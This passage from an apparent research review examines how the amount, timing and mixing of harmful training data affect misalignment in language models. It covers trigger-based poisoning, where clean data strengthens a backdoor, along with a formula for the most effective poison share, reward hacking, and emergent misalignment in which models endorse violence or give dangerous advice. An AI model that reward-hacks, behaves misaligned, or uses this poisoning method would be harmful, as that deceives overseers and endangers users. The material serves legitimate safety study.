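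That explanation does not fit the biology results, where models that knew less were safer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose limiting it to what they call propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request. A model can do these things without precise knowledge, so removing examples does not make it incapable of them. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without them has little for an attacker to recover.

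To test this idea, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They measured how often the models complied with 250 harmful requests, as judged by another model. The filtered model and its variants resisted fine-tuning attacks only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, and were much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. In the biology experiment, by contrast, filtering had made models more resistant to few-shot attacks.

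This contrast supports the distinction between knowledge and propensity, but other differences could also explain it. The biology models were four times as large and had no instruction tuning, and the filter and the outcome measured were also different. A better test would filter biological and toxic text separately from the same corpus and measure both knowledge and compliance in every model. The comparison of Maini and colleagues' models had only two arms, so it could not have revealed a turning point.

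The distinction between compliance and knowledge also has limits in practice, because many harmful requests require both. A model that agrees to help with a weapon may lack the knowledge to be useful. A developer could reasonably filter out technical instructions thoroughly while keeping some text that shows what abuse or manipulation looks like.

### Rewriting harmful text, and when to introduce it

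There is also an alternative to keeping harmful text or deleting it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, describe three ways in which *Safety Pretraining* made use of such text:

- A language model rewrote harmful passages, keeping the useful facts and explaining why the behaviour was unsafe.
- The most harmful passages became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses it.
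- Harmful passages received a special marker at random points, so that the model learned to associate the marker with harmful content.

The marker is also useful during generation. A procedure called SafeBeam takes several possible continuations and drops those the model is likely to follow with the marker.

*Safety Pretraining* used this material from the start. Sam and four other members of that team then varied when it entered training. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and adding the rewritten material after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Adding it later also left less time to train on it, as the table shows. The last column gives the average score on seven tests of general ability.

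| Safety material introduced | Tokens remaining, billions | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 37.2% |
| After 20% | 480 | 36.7% |
| After 60% | 240 | 35.6% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% |

The main endpoint was the success rate of harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the material was added after 20% or 60% of training, and least safe when it was never added. Adding it at an intermediate point also gave the best protection against GCG, the automated jailbreak attack that Li and colleagues had used. The four arms were enough to detect a non-monotonic relationship, and these endpoints showed one.

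The best starting point differed on other measures. With SafeBeam, models were safest when the material was present from the beginning. Introducing the material early also made it easier for a linear probe to tell safe text from harmful text, and models refused fewer harmless requests. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the plotted results for ordinary sampling are best when the material starts at 0% or 20%, although the paper's abstract recommends 20% to 60%.

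Sam and colleagues report variation over five seeds for ordinary sampling but none for SafeBeam, which gives the same output every time. The seeds therefore seem to affect only how a finished model generates text, with one pretraining run per start time. If so, the error bars do not show whether the same start time would be best if pretraining were repeated. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of starting later from that of seeing less safety material. It shows that rewritten material can be better than none, but it did not test whether rewriting harmful text is better than leaving it alone, because no arm kept the text in its original form.

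### The same amount of bad data in a different order

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, kept the total amount fixed and changed only the order. They used tiny models and an artificial language of short personal profiles. Rules linked some of the details, so that anyone named Alice, for example, had to be a builder. Sentences that broke a rule counted as misaligned. These sentences stood in for harmful data, though they were harmless in themselves, because the later fine-tuning used only sentences that obeyed the rules.

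The researchers trained 20 models with different seeds on each of several data schedules. The main comparison was between a schedule that kept rule-breaking sentences at 40% of the data and one that raised their share from 5% to 80%, averaging 40%. Other schedules lowered the share from 80% to 5% or held it at 5% or 80%. The main outcome was how likely a fine-tuned model was to break a rule when a prompt directly called for that rule.

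| Share of rule-breaking sentences | Average share | Rule-breaking after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 5% | Low |
| Rising from 5% to 80% | 40% | About as low as with a constant 5% |
| Constant 40% | 40% | Higher than with the rising share |
| Falling from 80% to 5% | 40% | About as high as with a constant 80% |
| Constant 80% | 80% | High |

Just before fine-tuning, models on the falling schedule broke fewer rules than models on the rising one, since their recent data had been cleaner. Fine-tuning reversed that order. The early exposure had left an effect that neither cleaner pretraining data nor fine-tuning removed. Measuring only the sentences the models wrote freely would have missed this effect, because all the models almost stopped breaking rules in those sentences.

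This is probably because the network's first layer settles early in training. Models that began with mostly rule-abiding sentences relied more on this layer to detect when a rule applied. With 20 runs per schedule, the effect of order is well established for these small models, but much larger models trained on real text may behave differently.

The harmful proportion is an incomplete measure of dose because timing also matters: three schedules with the same 40% average had different results. The three constant schedules give no sign that the trend reverses between 5% and 80%. Every schedule included some rule-breaking sentences, so the experiment cannot show whether a small share is better than none.

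Another experiment in the same paper produced something like a non-monotonic relationship. Bruijns and colleagues taught even smaller models two harmless tasks, copying either the first or the last symbol of a string, and then trained them to refuse one task but not the other. Models that had seen the tasks equally often also tended to refuse the task they were supposed to keep doing. This happened much less when the tasks were split 15% to 85%, regardless of which was rarer. If the dose is the share of one task, interference was worst when the shares were equal and lower on both sides.

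The unequal mixtures led the models to learn one task before the other, which the researchers think encouraged separate internal mechanisms. In the main version, where the mixture began unequal and gradually became equal, the directions representing the two tasks were nearly at right angles. With equal mixtures throughout, they almost coincided. Li and colleagues explained their result by a similar separation, but attributed it to more toxic text. Here the separation depended on balance and order, so adding data could in principle make two behaviours harder to separate. The unequal mixtures were run with only five seeds each, and neither task resembles toxic speech.

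### More misaligned data can help misalignment spread

Harmful pretraining data may also affect how a model responds to harmful data later. Training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can cause broad bad behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier exposure to harmful data makes emergent misalignment spread further.

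They used artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers. In the easiest task, one answer was the last item in the sequence and the other was the first. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither was better. They pretrained four small models with misaligned answers making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. They then trained each model to give aligned answers everywhere. Finally, they trained it for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain (one family of sequences).

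The outcome measured was the rate of misaligned answers across the 95 combinations of task and domain not used in the final training. When the final training used the easiest task, this rate stayed between 15% and 18% regardless of the pretraining data. When it used the hardest task, the rate rose from about 7% at the lowest dose to about 15% at the highest. The rate also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on the trained combination, which suggests that the increase was not only due to the final training working better on models that had seen more misaligned answers.

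Askin and colleagues suggest that for a hard task, a model needs to have seen misaligned answers in pretraining before it can apply them widely. If so, the familiarity that seemed useful in the experiment on toxic text would also have a drawback, because a clearer representation of bad behaviour could make the behaviour easier both to suppress and to bring back.

Four doses could have revealed a turn between 32.5% and 100%, but the hardest task showed a rising trend. The lowest dose was higher than any Li and colleagues tested, so the experiment provides no evidence about the low proportions that matter most in practice. The researchers report no repeated pretraining runs. Misaligned answers also replaced aligned ones, whereas Li and colleagues added toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text. The wider spread could therefore come from training on too few aligned answers.

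### A turn in a 120-billion-parameter model

The largest experiment to report a non-monotonic curve used midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, wanted a model to learn useful things from flawed post-training data without picking up its bad behaviour. Their method taught the model in advance to associate bad behaviour with a special "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented token. For the main experiments they used a base model with 120 billion parameters and proceeded in four stages:

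1. They midtrained it on synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave in quarantine mode but behave well outside it.
2. They fine-tuned it on 200,000 ordinary conversations so that it could act as an assistant.
3. They fine-tuned it on about 18,000 conversations containing risky medical, financial or sporting advice, with an instruction placing it in quarantine mode.
4. They tested it without that instruction.

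The synthetic documents count as harmful data because they quote the bad behaviour at length, even though they also explain that it is wrong. The dose was the number of tokens in these documents, not their share of the training data. The researchers trained nine models with doses from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. They measured the rate of misaligned answers to 280 new questions about medicine, finance and sport, and the average rate on six broader tests of behaviours such as deception and compliance with forbidden requests.

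A dose of 10 million tokens had little effect. As the dose increased further, misalignment fell steeply, reached its lowest point at 300 million tokens, and then rose again. On the broader tests, misalignment stayed roughly level until after 750 million. The table includes a separate model from the main experiment, which was also trained on 300 million tokens of these documents.

| Synthetic documents | Risky advice | Broader tests |
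|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 300 million tokens, main experiment | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 300 million tokens, dose experiment | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 1.8 billion tokens, dose experiment | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Nine doses are enough to show a trend reversing, but the researchers seem to have done only one midtraining run at each dose. The error bars come from fine-tuning each midtrained model on five versions of the risky advice, including one in German and one in capital letters. They show that the result does not depend on one version of the advice, but they do not show how much it would change if the researchers repeated the midtraining.

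The two models at 300 million tokens, which were trained on different samples of documents, give a rough idea of that variation. Their scores differed by 0.05 on risky advice and 0.02 on the broader tests. The rises from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens were larger, at 0.12 and 0.07, but one pair of runs is too few to measure chance variation properly. In related reinforcement learning experiments that used several seeds, misalignment stayed low in some runs and spread in others, even with the same method.

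The initial fall is therefore well supported, since every model trained on at least 100 million tokens of the documents stayed well below the level seen without them. The later rise is plausible and worth testing again, but the evidence is too limited to place the turning point at exactly 300 million tokens. That amount also did not work equally well for every model. At 30 billion parameters the method did not work consistently, and at 550 billion it reduced misalignment on the broader tests but made little difference to risky advice.

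O'Brien, Young and colleagues suggest that the rise may occur because language models have trouble learning negations and conditions from ordinary documents. Each synthetic document shows bad behaviour but limits it to quarantine mode. With enough documents, the examples might begin to affect the model more than the condition does. This would be another case of two one-way processes combining to produce a U-shaped curve, but the researchers have not tested this explanation. Larger doses presumably also meant more training steps, which could have their own effect.

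The researchers also wrote documents in which quarantine mode was harmless, for example making the model relate every question to baking. On average, these documents reduced misalignment by about 9 percentage points on risky advice and 13 on the broader tests, compared with about 32 and 20 for the harmful versions. Much of the improvement on the broader tests seems to come from teaching the model that a special mode exists, rather than from the harmful content. Repeating the nine doses with the baking documents would show whether the later rise depends on harmful content.

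## How clean data can strengthen harmful fine-tuning data

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported that harmful examples that did almost nothing on their own had a large effect once they were mixed with clean examples of the same kind. When the researchers held the size of the dataset constant, the unwanted behaviour was most common at an intermediate harmful proportion and disappeared at both extremes. This curve is an inverted U, with the least safe results in the middle, whereas the middle was the safest in Li and colleagues' experiment on toxic text. Clean examples would be expected to weaken the harmful ones or, at worst, make no difference. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that they made no difference, because the effect depended on the number of harmful examples and not on their share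 of the data.

The name refers to the belief that a homeopathic remedy grows stronger with dilution, which is pseudoscience in medicine. All the experiments involve a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show. The trigger appears in every harmful example and in no clean ones. Clarke and colleagues call the harmful examples poisoned. After fine-tuning, they asked each model questions unrelated to its training, with and without the trigger, and counted the answers that showed the unwanted trait.

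### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German. It relied on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, instructed to answer only in German. It continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael, whose name was the trigger. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists for other users without the instruction, and none of the lists in either set contained a German word.

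A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and other users never. They then fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the harmful proportion:

| Harmful proportion | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 58.7% |
| 100% | 0% |

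The middle figure is the highest point of the curve. It is the average of three training runs with 50 answers each, or 88 German answers out of 150. Chance in the scoring could not plausibly produce that many if the true rate were zero.

The exact height and position of the peak are less certain. In a second set of runs, with newly generated data and one training setting changed, the rate was only 36.7% at a harmful proportion of 30% and peaked at 46.0% at 35%. Teachers instructed to use Spanish or French gave curves of the same shape, with peaks of 27.3% and 32.7%. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from another developer, also showed the rise and fall.

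When the total number of lists is fixed, each poisoned list replaces a clean one, so two quantities change at once. Changing either one alone mostly moved the rate in one direction. With 100,000 clean lists, increasing the number of poisoned lists from 400 to 5,000 raised the rate from 0% to 72.0%. Adding clean lists while keeping 5,000 poisoned lists also raised the rate. The inverted U therefore comes from two one-way processes, as in the invented example of post-training, but here the researchers could vary each one separately.

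### Training steps and the trigger

Adding clean lists to a fixed number of poisoned ones also makes training longer, which could explain the rise by itself. Clarke and colleagues checked this by training students on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. These students still never answered in German. Another group trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and their rate of German answers never exceeded 4.0%. These checks cover the two ends of the range but not the mixtures in between. The curve with a fixed total does not have this problem, because training on 30,000 lists takes equally long whatever they contain.

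Removing the names from all the examples, poisoned and clean, reduced the rate of German responses to 0% in all nine settings tested. Some of those settings had produced German more than 90% of the time with the names in place. So the students needed some feature that distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

### Inoculation prompting

The experiment closest to a real safety concern used a training method called inoculation prompting. Developers often have data that teaches a model something useful along with something they do not want. With inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. As a simple example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When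 the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model. If a model already speaks Spanish because the prompt tells it to, training would do little to change how it behaves elsewhere. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method at the same time, found supporting evidence. The more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the starting model followed instructions too poorly for any of them to bring out the behaviour, but some still worked as inoculations.

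Inoculation prompting can greatly reduce emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut it from around 7% of answers to 0.3% or less in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. The method is less effective against sycophancy. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models seldom corrected a user's false claim, a task that requires more than suppressing the habit of agreeing.

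Researchers also dispute why inoculation prompting works. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that a model can tie everything it learns to whatever fixed text accompanied the training examples. Removing that text at test time then hides the learned behaviour, even if the text never asked for it. In some of their experiments, irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits. Using many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, which makes it harder to tie behaviour to one wording, often brought the unwanted trait back. They acknowledge that each result comes from a single training run and that they could not determine how much of inoculation prompting's usual effect this mechanism explains.

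If they are even partly right, an inoculation prompt could act as a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that prompts resembling it can bring the bad behaviour back. A developer who adds the prompt only to the examples known to be bad would also create the contrast that homeopathic learning depends on, since the remaining clean examples would lack the prompt.

### Reward hacking

Clarke and colleagues tested this with reward hacking, which means satisfying the stated measure of success while missing the point of the task. In one example, a user who asks for a definition and will score it by its proportion of technical terms gets just a list of such terms. These low-stakes examples came with an inoculation prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, under an ordinary assistant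 prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

The endpoint was the percentage of misaligned answers to 56 questions unrelated to the training tasks.

| Training data | With inoculation prompt | With ordinary assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 20% poisoned | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| 27% poisoned | 15.7% | 3.7% |
| 100% poisoned | 6.7% | 3.2–5.9% |

The range in the last row covers the individual runs at every harmful proportion. Some of the misaligned answers were dangerous. One assured a user that a four-year-old who might have swallowed a button battery would be fine.

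The shape of the dose-response curve depends on the test prompt. It is an inverted U with the inoculation prompt and flat with the ordinary prompt. Someone who tested only the fully poisoned model would find little wrong under either prompt, and could wrongly conclude that the examples were safe to include in a larger dataset.

The increase is smaller than in the German experiment but is unlikely to be an artefact of the scoring. The researchers tested each run at five points in training and reported the one with the most misaligned answers, which slightly inflates the rates. Models trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% when measured the same way, so 5.4% is a fairer baseline for the 15.7% than 4.3%. All runs had the same number of training steps. However, the three runs at each dose used the same set of examples, so they do not show how much the result would change with a different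 sample.

### Bird names and handwritten digits

Two further experiments used no teacher model. In the first, the poisoned examples answered Michael's request for a bird species with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Earlier research had found that training on such names can make a model adopt a nineteenth-century persona in general. The clean examples answered other users with names from the same book that are still in use.

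With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10.0% of answers to Michael showed the persona. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma. In training sets fixed at 5,000 examples, Qwen's average rate was between 39.4% and 61.2% when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned, and neither model exceeded 4.9% when none were or when 60% or more were. These percentages are probably too high. Another language model judged the answers, and when a person checked 220 that it had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent one. Most of the rest contained scattered archaic language, which also appeared only in answers to Michael, so the difference between his answers and other users' remains.

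The second experiment trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The researchers then added the patch to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training. With 500 poisoned digits and no clean ones from 0 to 4 in the training data, the classifier classified 9.8% of these images as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, averaged over 20 runs. The classifier almost never made this mistake without the patch.

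The classifier read nearly all images of the digits 0 to 4 with the patch as 7, with or without clean data. Before the researchers added clean data, it also read 83.5% of the images of these digits without the patch as 7. Adding clean data therefore limited an existing error to images with the patch for 0 to 4, but in the same classifier it spread the error to 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never been poisoned.

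### Which clean data has this effect

Clean examples had the most effect when they resembled the poisoned ones closely but lacked the trigger and the trait. For the reward-hacking experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the poisoned examples at 20% and replaced the rest:

| Clean data | Misaligned answers with inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
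| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| School mathematics | 6.0% |
| None (100% poisoned) | 6.7% |

The size of the dataset cannot explain the rise. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the effect. Replacing half of them lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. For the digit classifier, adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of the clean digits from 0 to 4 left the error rate at 6.2%.

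### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship but penalises large coefficients. Their model predicts the trait from two inputs, one for the training task and one for the trigger. The penalty represents the tendency of fine-tuning to leave a model close to where it started.

In poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could explain the trait, and the penalty on coefficient size determines which one the regression links to it. The task affects the whole prompt and the form of the answer, while the trigger is only a name, so a small coefficient on the task can fit the data as well as a large one on the trigger, at a lower penalty. The regression therefore links German to number lists, and because ordinary questions contain no number lists, the German never appears.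 Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which rules out that link and leaves the trigger as the only explanation.

The result is a formula for how much of the trait the student should show on ordinary questions that contain the trigger:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

- L is the expected share of the trait that the student learns to associate with the trigger, from 0 to 1.
- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
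- q is how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
- a is the strength of the penalty on the task. It has the same effect as a extra examples that contain the task but not the trait.
- c is the equivalent for the trigger, and is much larger than a.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500, which they did not estimate from the experiments. With these values, c/a is 30, so without clean data L stays below 1/31, or about 3%, however many poisoned examples there are. With unlimited clean data and q above 0, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p). That is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples but 0.06 for 100, so clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples.

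To find the worst mixture for a fixed total N, replace n_c with N − n_p. L is largest when c/n_p + c/(a + q(N − n_p)) is smallest. As n_p grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their slopes cancel when

1/n_p² = q/(a + q(N − n_p))²

Taking square roots gives a + q(N − n_p) = √q·n_p, and therefore

n_p = (a + qN)/(√q + q)

For N = 30,000 and the illustrative constants, this is 15,025 poisoned examples when q = 1, or about 50% of the data. When q = 0.2, it is about 9,350, or 31%. The formula for L gives these curves:

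| Harmful proportion | L for q = 1 | L for q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both curves are nearly flat around their peaks, so the peaks would be hard to locate with a few runs per dose. This may partly explain why the peak in the German experiment moved between the two sets of runs.

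When a is small compared with qN, the worst harmful proportion is close to √q/(1 + √q), which never exceeds one half. A peak at 30% to 35% implies a q of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the number lists. For the bird names, a peak at 15% or below would require a q of at most about 0.03, which is surprisingly low given that the clean examples answered the same requests with names from the same book. The regression reproduces the shape of the curves, but it cannot predict where they peak without an independent measure of q.

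### Evidence for the mechanism

The account predicts that training only on poisoned lists should shift a student's activations slightly towards German on every prompt, while training on a mixture should shift them a long way, but only for Michael. Clarke and colleagues measured how far two students' activations had moved from the original model's in the direction that an instruction to speak German would push them. The student trained only on poisoned lists had moved by 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, although it never answered in German. The student trained on the mixture had moved by 600 units for Michael, and its shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. These results fit the prediction fairly well, but they come from one student of each kind.

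In a separate mathematical study, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) show that a penalty on large coefficients can also reverse the effect of poisoning in other ways. They analysed simple classifiers and varied how strongly the trigger stood out in the training data. As the trigger became more conspicuous, the weight that the classifier placed on it first rose and then fell, because a classifier needs little weight on a very conspicuous trigger to fit the poisoned examples. An image network trained with 5% poisoned data showed the same pattern. One of their formulas also implies that a higher harmful proportion increases this weight when the trigger is weak and reduces it when the trigger is strong. However, their experiments held that proportion fixed, and their model has no equivalent of the shared task central to homeopathic learning.

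### What the regression leaves out

Gemma learned the trait from large amounts of poisoned data alone, although according to the regression no amount should have been enough. Its highest rate of German answers averaged 26% with 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, 76% with 100,000, and 100% with 200,000. The curve's return to zero at its right-hand end therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as the harmful proportion.

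The formula also fails for very small doses. It implies that more clean data of the same kind always strengthens the effect, but with 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data eventually weakened it. This happened when a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update, contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. The regression has no batches and no optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the model, yet results differed sharply between optimizers. In one setting, Gemma's rate of answering in German reached 88% to 98% with AdamW, which adapts the size of each change, but stayed at zero with plain gradient descent, which does not. The researchers caution that the models trained with gradient descent may have trained too little.

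Another result that doesn't match the formula comes from a version of the number experiment in which the teacher gave Michael misaligned answers. A student trained on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave him misaligned answers 70% of the time. With 150,000 of each, the rate was 26%, although the formula predicts that the rate rises when both amounts increase.

### How far the result extends

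The language models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the poisoned datasets themselves. Nearly all the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The one test that updated every parameter used Gemma on the German task. All nine runs learned to answer Michael in German, but six later stopped doing so. None of nine comparable LoRA runs stopped. The two groups had different learning rates, so the fine-tuning method may not have caused the difference. The study did not test pretraining, where Li and colleagues added their toxic text.

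The effect also did not appear with every kind of harmful data. Clarke and colleagues did not find it with risky financial advice, which made Qwen3-8B misaligned on its own. After training on 1,500 pieces of this advice with no trigger, the model gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions reduced the rate to between 3.4% and 6.4%, as dilution normally would. When the advice carried an inoculation prompt and the ordinary instructions did not, the rate was just as low when the model was tested without the prompt, but 49% to 54% when it was tested with it.

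## Thresholds and the limits of the test that finds them

In the reward-hacking experiment by Clarke and colleagues, harmful examples looked harmless unless the test included the inoculation prompt. Similarly, several studies report thresholds below which harmful data seems to have no effect, but these doses may look safe only because the tests could not detect the harm.

### Three curves that look the same at low doses

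A dose-response curve can look flat at low doses for three reasons. There may be a true threshold, so that small doses have no effect. The effect may begin with the smallest dose but grow slowly before rising steeply. Or the effect may already be sizeable, but the test is too small or too insensitive to detect it.

Toxicologists have biological reasons to expect true thresholds. According to *Basic concepts of mixture toxicity and relevance for risk evaluation and regulation*, below a certain concentration a toxic substance hardly interacts with its target in the body, and organisms constantly break down and excrete small amounts of harmful substances. Language-model training has no obvious equivalent of excretion, because every example adjusts the model's parameters a little.

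An invented example shows how a steep curve can look like a threshold. Suppose a model gives bad answers at a rate of 40·p⁴/(p⁴ + 50⁴) percent, where p is the percentage of its training data that is harmful. This rate is above zero for any p above zero, so there is no threshold. The last three columns give the chance that a test finds no bad answers.

| Harmful proportion | True rate of bad answers | None in 100 answers | None in 1,000 | None in 10,000 |
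|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.064% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 2.4% | 9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A researcher who collected 100 answers per arm would probably report a threshold between 10% and 25%, but with 10,000 answers per arm from the same models, they would probably find one between 5% and 10%, or lower.

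### The no-observed-adverse-effect level

Toxicologists call the highest tested dose without evidence of harm the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. The next dose up, which shows significant harm, is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*). Regulators traditionally divide the NOAEL by safety margins to set an acceptable intake for people. The NOAEL is still the usual starting point for pesticides, according to the *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process*.

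*Update: use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) warns against treating the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose with no statistically significant adverse effect, as a harmless dose. In one of its examples, researchers weighed groups of 10 animals at five doses and found significant weight loss at 215 mg per kg of body weight but not at 76. The NOAEL was therefore 76 mg/kg, although the data could not rule out a weight loss of up to 4.7% at that dose. In another study with 10 animals per group, the NOAEL for a stomach disorder was 450 mg/kg. The data could not rule out that this dose caused the disorder in up to 47% of the animals that would not otherwise have developed it.

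In a study with small groups, only a large effect reaches statistical significance. Such a study therefore tends to give a higher no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), which makes the chemical look safer. The NOAEL also depends on which doses the study used, because it has to be one of the doses tested.

The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) also depends on which endpoints a study measures. Toxicologists find the highest dose without a detected effect for each endpoint, then take the lowest of these as the NOAEL for the whole study. Adding a more sensitive endpoint can lower that figure but never raise it.

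### What zero bad answers can rule out

If a language model gives bad answers at a rate r, the chance that n independent answers are all acceptable is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 100 answers, this chance falls to 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. A model that gives no bad answers in 100 may therefore still have a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, a million similar questions would produce nearly 30,000 bad answers.

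This upper limit is approximately 3/n, so 1,000 clean answers lower it to about 0.3%. The calculation assumes that the answers come from a fair sample of the questions the model will face. A hundred answers to one question provide little evidence about other questions, and even a large number of answers from one model does not show how a second model trained on the same data with a new seed would behave.

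If the control model gives no bad answers in 100, a model trained on harmful data must give at least six in 100 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided Fisher's exact test. A model with a true rate of 3% would give six or more only about one time in twelve, so the researcher would usually record no observed effect.

### Emergent misalignment and its usual test

Most of the thresholds researchers have reported concern emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) traces its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

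Many later studies reuse the original test, in which a model answers a few open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

That cut-off can create a threshold of its own. If harmful data lowers a model's typical alignment score from 90 to 40, its answers get much worse, but the misalignment rate may not change. Domingues and colleagues note that reported rates also depend on the questions and on which model judges the answers. Their alternative test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. When they applied it to 8 models and 13 training sets, models with similar overall rates sometimes behaved badly in quite different ways.

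*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected whether models became misaligned, and it recommends controlling for response length. Model size may also move the threshold. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), insecure code produced consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. A report of a threshold such as "25% is safe" should therefore specify the model, the data and the test.

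### An internal change at 5%

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a threshold by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and the other mixed good and subtly bad health advice.

The researchers tested each model on 44 prompts and counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical actions, a stricter standard than the original test used. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice data was incorrect. For code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild. The researchers add that 25% is not a lower limit, since earlier data-poisoning studies had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of poisoned data.

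The researchers also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into separate features, 2.1 million in this case. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o to strengthen this feature made it misaligned, while weakening the feature in misaligned models made them behave better.

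This feature was already substantially more active in models trained on 5% incorrect data, for both code and health advice, even though the same models scored 0% on the behavioural test's 44 prompts. If the feature's activity has a threshold, it must lie below 5%.

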